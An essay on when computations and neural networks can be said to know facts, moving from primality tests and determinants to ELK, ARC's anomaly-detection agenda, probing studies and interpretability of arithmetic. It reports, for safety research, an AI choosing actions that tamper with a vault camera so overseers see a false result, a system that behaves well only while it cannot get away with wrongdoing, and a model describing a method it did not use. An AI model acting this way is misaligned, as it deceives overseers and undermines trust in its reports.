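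A reader of the post objected that we can't infer an agent's beliefs from its outputs unless we already know how rational it is. A bad chess move might come from a false belief about the position, or from a true belief that the agent failed to act on. The interpreter has to choose between these explanations, which the reader called "prescribing beliefs" rather than discovering them.

Christiano can live with this because of what he wants the definition to do. He is willing to let someone ascribe to an adding program a belief about which operations please God, because such an arbitrary belief doesn't make the program any harder to match. A question-answering system has to match only beliefs that the computation's own work has made accurate. He measures this from the point of view of a third party, whose expectations we can write as E. The first set of beliefs, E₁, dominates the second, E₂,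 if

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, the third party goes on trusting E₁ whatever it learns about how E₁ and E₂ compare. It might trust a computation that works out an answer but distrust one that has the same answer built in as a guess.

This reply doesn't help with step 6. If we are asking whether the box itself knows the factors, it matters a great deal that the box has beliefs about factors according to one procedure and beliefs about what pleases God according to another. We need a reason to prefer the first procedure, and the natural candidate is that the box's success depends on getting the factors right.

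### Using a fact to predict better

The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, comes close to using that reason. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model to predict camera footage, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed a diamond. If the model correctly predicts that video, it seems to know about the tampering, because it had to take the tampering into account.

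One proposal is that a model knows the value of X only if it behaves differently depending on X in order to predict better. This resembles Shea's view, with training as the process that shapes the task. Its authors say the criterion definitely isn't well defined, but they think they can make progress on cases where a model obviously knows something and leave borderline cases until later.

The criterion excludes some cases that other accounts allow. The program that contains the factors of RSA-260 but never answers any question doesn't know them, because nothing it does depends on them. A table that prints its stored factors does depend on them, and its builder arranged this so that the answers would be right. The table therefore comes close to knowing its answers, even though it can't factor anything.

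Even if a model knows that someone has tampered with the camera, training it to report this is difficult. Suppose the model keeps track of what is at every position in space, while people think in terms of where the diamond is. An honest reporting program could search the positions for the diamond and translate the result. Another program could predict what a person would conclude from the video and report that. The two would give the same answers in training if people could always tell what had happened in the training examples, but only the first would be right after tampering that people can't detect.

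Another worry is that the translation could be more complicated than the model itself. The structure that users are looking for could then come from the reporting program instead of the model. This is the waterfall problem again, and it also affects researchers who train probes on neural networks.

### A composite number that passes as prime

Unlike the cases so far, some computations depend on a fact without ever producing a state that might represent it. One example is the Fermat test for whether a number n is prime. We pick a whole number a below n, calculate a^n, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and repeated squaring makes the calculation fast even when n has many digits.

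For 8051 and a = 2, the remainder is 4548, so 8051 fails the test and must be composite. It fails because of its factors, but the test doesn't search for them, and 4548 isn't a multiple of either one.

The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of a. This follows from Fermat's little theorem. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For the three factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560. So a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any factor that doesn't divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If a factor does divide a, both a^561 and a leave a remainder of 0. So a^561 − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

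Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest. They are rare, but W. R. Alford, Andrew Granville and Pomerance proved in 1994 that there are infinitely many.

The result for 561 depends on its factors. Replacing 17 with 13 gives 429, which fails when a = 2. But none of the calculations for 561 has to contain the number 3, 11 or 17. If we describe the test as a factor detector, we have to say that the effects of 561's factors happen to cancel out exactly.

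On a strict reading of Dretske, passing the test never carries the information that a number is prime, even for 113327, because some composite numbers pass too. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, people use the test because passing tracks primality, so the result for 561 misrepresents it as prime. Under Christiano's procedure, we would say that the program knows 113327 is "probably prime," because most composite numbers would have failed.

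The criterion from *Eliciting latent knowledge* distinguishes the test's result on 8051 from its result on 561. The test rejects 8051 because 8051 has factors, and this kind of dependence makes the test accurate. So we might say the test knows that 8051 is composite, but not which factors it has, since almost any others would have led to the same rejection. With 561, the output depends on the particular factors, but that dependence causes a mistake, so an output can depend on a fact without the test knowing it.

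### A factor that appears by accident

The Miller–Rabin test detects that Carmichael numbers are composite by examining smaller powers. To test 561 with a = 2, we halve 560 until we get an odd number, 35. Then we start from 2^35 and square repeatedly, keeping only the remainders after division by 561.

| Power | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |

Dividing 67² by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 divides 67² − 1, which equals 66 × 68. Shor's algorithm uses the same algebra. If 561 were prime, it would have to divide 66 or 68, but it divides neither, so it is composite. Euclid's algorithm then finds in two divisions that 66 and 561 share the factor 33. It also finds that 68 and 561 share the factor 17.

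Miller–Rabin itself doesn't take this last step. It outputs "composite" as soon as it finds an unexpected square root of 1, and then stops. So for a moment the program contains a number from which anyone could quickly calculate a factor, but the program doesn't use it for that. (With most composite numbers, including 8051 when a = 2, the test finds no such square root and gives no easy way to find a factor.)

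By Kirsh's measure, 67 makes a factor nearly explicit, provided the system can run Euclid's algorithm. Christiano's rule probably also lets us ascribe the factor. Euclid's algorithm is fast even on numbers nobody can yet factor, so computing the factor from the square root is the easy part of factoring.

On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, the square root represents only that 561 is composite, because the program uses it only to reach that conclusion. The criterion from *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the same result, since the program would reject the number whatever its factors were. These accounts seem right about step 6. Someone who wants to learn the factor should look at 67, but a program that discards 67 after printing "composite" doesn't know the factor in any sense that affects what it does. Adding one line of code that prints the shared factor would change this.

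### A matching that no step identifies

The determinant is an example with a different kind of hidden structure. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora each need one of three jobs. Ana can do jobs 1 and 2, Ben can do jobs 2 and 3, and Cora can do only job 1. A perfect matching gives each person a different job that they can do. To test whether one exists, we make a table with a 0 for each job a person can't do and an arbitrary nonzero number for each job they can.

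| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Cora | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant of the table is a sum with one term for each way of giving everyone a different job. Each term is the product of the corresponding numbers, with a plus or minus sign. Any assignment that gives someone a job they can't do contributes 0, so if no perfect matching exists, the determinant is 0. Here it is 84, which proves that a matching exists. The terms can also cancel to 0 when a matching exists, but this is unlikely if we choose the numbers at random from a large enough range.

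With many people, there are too many assignments to add up one by one. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, subtracts multiples of one row from another until every entry below the diagonal is 0. We subtract 4/5 of Ana's row from Cora's, then add 6/5 of Ben's row to Cora's. The diagonal entries are now 5, 2 and 42/5, and their product is 84.

Those entries pair Ana with job 1, Ben with job 2 and Cora with job 3, but Cora can't do job 3. The only perfect matching gives job 2 to Ana, job 3 to Ben and job 1 to Cora. So the calculation correctly shows that a matching exists, even though the positions that stand out most at the end are not the ones in that matching.

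We can still use the method to find the matching. We forbid one pairing at a time by changing its entry to 0, and restore the entry only if the determinant becomes 0. This procedure, which resembles the self-reduction for satisfiability, shows that a solver can provide an answer across several runs without any single run representing it, as the yes-or-no oracle did for the factors of 8051. Someone who thinks of know-how as an ability can say that the whole procedure knows how to find matchings, but nothing in the first run has to represent one.

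### Telling different mechanisms apart

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, uses these mathematical examples in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* to consider when it might be impossible to find out what produced an output. A number can pass the Fermat test because it is prime or because it is a composite whose factors happen to make it pass. Similarly, a predicted video can show a safe diamond because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. A search for a number that passes the test and has some other property that is rare among primes but common among composites may find a Carmichael number. In the same way, a search for actions that lead to good-looking video might find ones that tamper with the camera.

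ARC conjectures that whenever two sufficiently different mechanisms can produce the same output, there is an efficient way to tell which one produced it. For example, the Miller–Rabin test distinguishes primes from Carmichael numbers. When the post appeared, its author knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms that nobody could efficiently tell apart.

The two obfuscated programs, one of which calculates x while the other stores f(x), are not by themselves a counterexample to the conjecture, because they are separate programs and the conjecture is about different ways in which a single function can give the same output. Turning them into a counterexample would take further work and may not be possible.

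One reason given for finding the conjecture plausible is that it would be strange for hidden structure to affect a computation's output without being detectable. Primality tests and determinants weaken this intuition, because their results depend on factors and matchings that they don't make explicit. The conjecture would also have consequences for every kind of circuit, including those that encode problems in number theory, so it would be surprising if it had no exceptions. The lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence because nobody has precisely defined "different mechanisms."

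Even if a method for telling two mechanisms apart exists, it may be hard to find. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone had a fast test that reliably caught Carmichael numbers, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from the first test to the second. The author estimated a chance of about 20 percent that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering.

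If the conjecture is false, a model might predict the video perfectly and yet, in a sense, "not know" whether the diamond is safe. No efficient procedure could get the answer from its internal states, so the model couldn't report it even if it tried to be honest. The author warns that this wouldn't make the model harmless, because it could still choose actions that lead to disaster. He also suggests that such cases may arise only for facts like primality, which lack interesting internal structure, and that a model that understands a vault's mechanics in detail might be unable to miss the tampering in this way.

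ARC hoped to use differences between mechanisms to detect unusual behaviour. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as separating cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Xu said he wanted some assurance that a system would use the same kinds of reasoning in new situations as it had in training. Good behaviour in training doesn't provide this, since a system that always checked whether it could get away with murder would behave well as long as it found that it couldn't.

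David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of this programme. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he says it has always been somewhat unclear what counts as explaining a model's behaviour well enough. An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks.

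ARC has since adopted a more measurable target. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC wants methods that predict the distribution of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, and that are certifiably at least as accurate as running the network on a sample of inputs. Such a method could estimate how often a model would predict that the diamond is safe, but that estimate alone wouldn't show whether the diamond was really there.

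## What has been found inside neural networks that answer correctly

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Anyone who runs the network can record all of these numbers, which are called activations. GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion adjustable parameters, produces 4,096 activations at each layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The activations have no labels, and a single one may mean nothing by itself.

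A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from the activations. Suppose we want to know whether a network encodes whether a number is even. We run the network on a few thousand numbers, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict "even" or "odd" from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "even" if the total is above zero. After training sets the weights, we test the probe on new numbers.

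### When the probe does the work

If a probe is accurate, either the network or the probe worked out the fact. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that when activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. This is the waterfall problem again, with the probe doing the translating. A layer that stored only the number 8051 could then seem to contain its factors.

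Hewitt and Liang added a control task to test how much a probe could learn by itself. In the real task, the probe labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of a language network called ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

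| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly anything, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Taking selectivity into account can also change which layer looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that individual words are easier to recognise there.

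Other researchers soon found problems with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that turns the probing task into a prompt for the network, and it scored 74.48 percent on the control task. This made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for learning random labels.

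*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A complicated probe counts against the result, much as a long reading program does in Demski's measure.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internal workings, presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe's success reflects the network. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to probes trained on internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predict which states will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. To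 rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the reader's computational limits. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, an encrypted message can contain full information about an enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead choose a family V of prediction methods, such as all linear probes, and measure how much the message helps the best method in that family predict the plans.

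Let Y be the fact to predict and X the data that the reader sees. H(Y) is the average surprise of the best method in V when it sees nothing, and H(Y | X) is the average surprise of the best method when it sees X. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the method gave to the true answer. The usable information is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

For example, if Y is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the surprise without X is one bit. If a probe that sees X always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the surprise falls to about 0.15 bits, so X contains about 0.85 bits of usable information.

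In Shannon's theory, processing data can't add information about anything else. Processing can add usable information, however. For example, decrypting a message makes its contents available to readers who couldn't have decrypted it themselves. One variable can also provide more usable information about a second than the second provides about the first. If V contains every efficient method and f is a one-way function, a reader who has x can compute f(x), but f(x) may be little help in finding x.

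We can use the measure to judge how much work a network has done. We compare how much a linear probe learns about the answer from the question alone with how much it learns from the network's activations. If it learns much more from the activations, the network has made the answer easier to read. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) emphasises that this kind of information depends on the observer, and notes that it can even be negative on a single example, when the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the data.

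### The remainder of a hidden factor

Researchers use the term "hidden cognition" for computation inside a network that doesn't show in its output. One argument about it supposes that we show a network only the product of two large primes, and that a linear probe on the network's activations reliably predicts the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. For 8051, which is 83 × 97, the remainder is 2. Finding this remainder for large numbers seems to take a great deal of computation, and a linear probe does only one multiplication and one addition per activation. So the network must have done nearly all the computation, even if nothing in it represents the remainder itself.

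The claim about the probe seems sound. A linear probe given the digits of N can't reliably compute even N's remainder after division by 3, because the remainder keeps cycling as the digits increase. The probe might perform one last step that the network left out, but it could not provide a factoring method.

An obvious worry is that N's remainder gives the answer away. These examples show that it doesn't.

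| Product | Remainder of product | Smaller prime | Remainder of smaller prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 = 5 × 11 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 91 = 7 × 13 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 77 = 7 × 11 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 8051 = 83 × 97 | 2 | 83 | 2 |

When divided by 3, the product N leaves a remainder of 1 if the two primes have the same remainder and 2 if they have different ones. Either way, the smaller prime's remainder could be 1 or 2. For large random primes, someone who knows only N's remainder will therefore guess right about half the time, so a probe has to do much better than 50 percent to show anything.

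A single remainder also gives much less information than a factor, and nobody has proved that finding it is as hard as factoring. When N leaves a remainder of 1, the task is equivalent to deciding whether some square leaves a remainder of N − 3 when divided by N. For 91 such a square exists, since 58² leaves 88, but for 55 no square leaves 52. Cryptographers believe that questions of this general kind are hard to answer without the factors, but this one could turn out to be easier than the rest.

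Using several probes would strengthen the argument, because enough remainders together identify a number. For example, dividing 83 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves 2, 3 and 6, and no other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same remainders. For a prime of 1024 binary digits, remainders from roughly 130 small primes would be enough. If probes could read all of these remainders for a prime factor of N, quick arithmetic could recover the factor. The network and its probes would then factor N together, since the probes and the arithmetic would be far too simple to do it alone.

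Badly chosen numbers could still produce a misleadingly high score. The primes below 100 form only 300 products of two different primes, so a network could memorise them all. If the test numbers share primes with the training numbers, the network may only have to recognise a familiar factor. If the two primes are always close together, both are near the square root of N. With 4,096 weights, the probe can also memorise almost any set of labels on 1,000 examples, so only its accuracy on new products counts as evidence.

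The argument also depends on factoring being hard, but only for one of its two claims. A linear probe is too weak to factor a number, even if there were a quick method. But if there were one, the network might have used it, and we couldn't conclude that it had done an enormous computation.

The argument is difficult to use in practice because of the sizes involved. A network with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. Trial division on a 20-digit number can take 10 billion divisions, and a 2048-bit number has 617 digits. No published method would let the network factor a number that long while reading it. If a probe succeeded anyway, we should first suspect that the factors had leaked into the data. With numbers short enough for the network to handle, a probe could succeed, but the network might be using a table or a shortcut, and the hardness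 of factoring gives us no reason to rule out either.

### A trigger that outlasts the behaviour

Olli Järviniemi tried the same idea on a much easier question in *An experiment on hidden cognition*, published in July 2024. He used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. Each prompt listed a user's gender, age, education, employment and other details, then asked for a short explanation of a topic. Järviniemi trained the model to include a form of the word "surprise" in its reply if the details met a complicated condition. For example, an employed man met it only if he had a doctorate, and an unemployed man only if he was married. He chose a complicated condition because a probe was unlikely to predict it accurately unless the model had done some of the computation.

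Before this training, the best linear probe correctly predicted whether a user met the condition 74 percent of the time, only somewhat better than guessing from the user's gender alone, which could be right about 65 percent of the time. After 100,000 training examples, the model's replies followed the rule about 99 percent of the time, and a probe at layer 13 was right every time.

Järviniemi then trained the model to give normal replies to everyone. After about 200 examples, the behaviour had almost disappeared, but probes could still predict the condition about 90 percent of the time, and about 85 percent of the time after 10,000 examples. So removing the behaviour didn't return the activations to their original state.

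Järviniemi says it isn't clear what 90 percent accuracy means here. The model might still evaluate the whole condition, or it might only track some details that usually go with it. He considers the experiment mostly uninformative and thinks meaningless, made-up features would have worked better, because the model already responds to features like age and gender.

He also briefly tried prompts such as "what's the median of this list." Sometimes he added that the answer would help with a harmful plan, which made the model refuse. Probes predicted the median about equally well whether or not the model refused, which suggests that the model worked out the answer even when it refused to give it. Finding a median is far easier than factoring, so this result supports the general idea but not the strong conclusion about large amounts of hidden work.

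### How language models add

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. To test whether the network uses it, researchers often replace some of the activations in one run with activations from another and see how the answer changes. This technique, called activation patching, has helped produce a fairly detailed picture of how language models add small numbers.

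In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59 and found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the one.

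Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three smaller models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 percent. They found that the models' activations represent each number as a position on a line and on four circles, with one full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. They call this shape a helix.

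On these circles, adding two numbers means adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. The table shows 36 + 59 on two of the circles.

| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| Every 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle that repeats every 100 could give the whole answer by itself if the model could read it precisely enough. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the circles that repeat more often could help get the last digit right.

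To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the first number changed, then patched in the activations for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average at the best layer. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, while a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the shape's flexibility doesn't alone explain the result. Removing the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing the activations.

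"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also reports roughly where each step happens. Layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together at the last token, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate how the model combines the two angles, but they suspect it uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix works less well for some other tasks, including integer division, where the statistical summary did better.

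In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They argue that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics," a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than with a general algorithm or a table of memorised sums.

When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one unit (or neuron) responds because the result is between 150 and 180. Others respond because the first number is even or falls in some range. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5 percent of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a rule that people can describe.

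The researchers then tested whether these rules matter. On average, switching off every neuron for one rule reduced accuracy more on the problems that rule covered than on other problems. Accuracy on the covered problems started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further partly because several other rules covered the same problem. The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, so the mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules.

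The two accounts may conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but it can get the last digit from the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J follow these cycles, and they allow that the clock method could be one of several working together. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such cycles play a part but think an explanation based on them leaves out many other rules. They also warn that they chose the categories of rules themselves, and that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

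On either account, the models compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, linear probes could read it accurately only from the final token at layer 16 of 32 onwards. It is less clear that this amounts to knowing how to add. By Aaronson's standard, knowing how to do something means having a method that handles a large range of questions in reasonable time. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but GPT-J gets about a fifth of these small sums wrong. It seems fair to credit it with partial know-how, as we would a pupil who usually gets small sums right by a mixture of tricks.

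The Claude model can describe carrying the one, which is a correct way to add, so it seems to have the fact that an intellectualist requires. But its circuits used a different method for 36 + 59. Unlike Goldman's savants, who couldn't report their computations at all, the model gave a fluent report of a computation it hadn't done. We therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to find out how it got an answer, even when the answer is right and the explanation describes a method that works.

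### Answers that a model recognises but doesn't give

A model may also contain evidence for the right answer but fail to output it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating the fraction of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. If a question has two acceptable answers, "NYC" and "New York City," and three plausible wrong ones, there are six pairs. A method that ranks the right answer higher in five of them scores 5/6.

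Gekhman and colleagues compare two kinds of scoring. External methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, including the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations. If the internal method ranks answers clearly better than every external one, they conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

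The researchers tested three models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, choosing facts that are hard to guess and have only one answer. They had each model produce 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked those answers as right or wrong. They trained the probe on separate questions.

The probe beat the external methods on all three models, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Google's Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one.

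Gekhman and colleagues describe these as cases where the model knows the answer perfectly but fails to generate it. "Perfectly" somewhat overstates the result, because the probe only had to rank the right name above the wrong ones on the list, not above every possible name. The right answer was also the only one on the list that hadn't come from the model, so the probe may have responded partly to some difference other than correctness.

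More importantly, the researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could pick it out. Recognising an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with factoring a large number. Still, when Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among 1,000 answers the model had generated itself, accuracy was 12 percent higher, in relative terms, than when the model gave its most likely answer. They estimate that a further 40 percent gain would be possible if the model produced the right answers often enough for the probe to choose them.

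Albert, by contrast, gave the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death without endorsing it, because he thought he was guessing. These models contain something that favours an answer they don't produce. If we judge beliefs by their effects on reasoning and behaviour, the case for saying the models believe that answer is weak, since whatever favours it has so little effect on what they print.

### Definitions without application

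In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues asked language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models often defined a concept correctly but failed to apply it. In one example, a model correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

Exams for people often assume that someone who can define a concept well can usually apply it too. For a model, this assumption needs its own evidence. The result resembles the case of the ski instructor who knows how a stunt is done but can't do it, except that finding a rhyme doesn't take physical strength. It is also the reverse of the addition results, in which models got answers by a method they didn't describe. So for these systems, the ability to use a method and the ability to describe it accurately are each weak evidence of the other.

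### Proofs from a network that outsiders can't open

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, which software can check line by line. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

If a proof passes the check, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, regardless of how the model found the proof. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript. They can then know the theorem is true without knowing anything about the model, just as someone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors.

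We learn less from the check about how the model works. If a result is new, the model can't have copied the whole proof from a table, though it may have combined steps from published work. The released files could be identical whether the model found a proof by careful reasoning or produced thousands of failed attempts for each success. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many attempts the model made and whether it used Lean to discard the failures. If it did, something in the combined system of model and Lean depended on whether each proof was right. We can't assume this for the manuscripts without formal proofs.

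Activation patching could provide evidence about how a network reaches its answers, but outside researchers can't use it on a network whose weights they don't have. The networks they have analyzed in most detail add two-digit numbers, a task that a lookup table with 10,000 entries could do without error.
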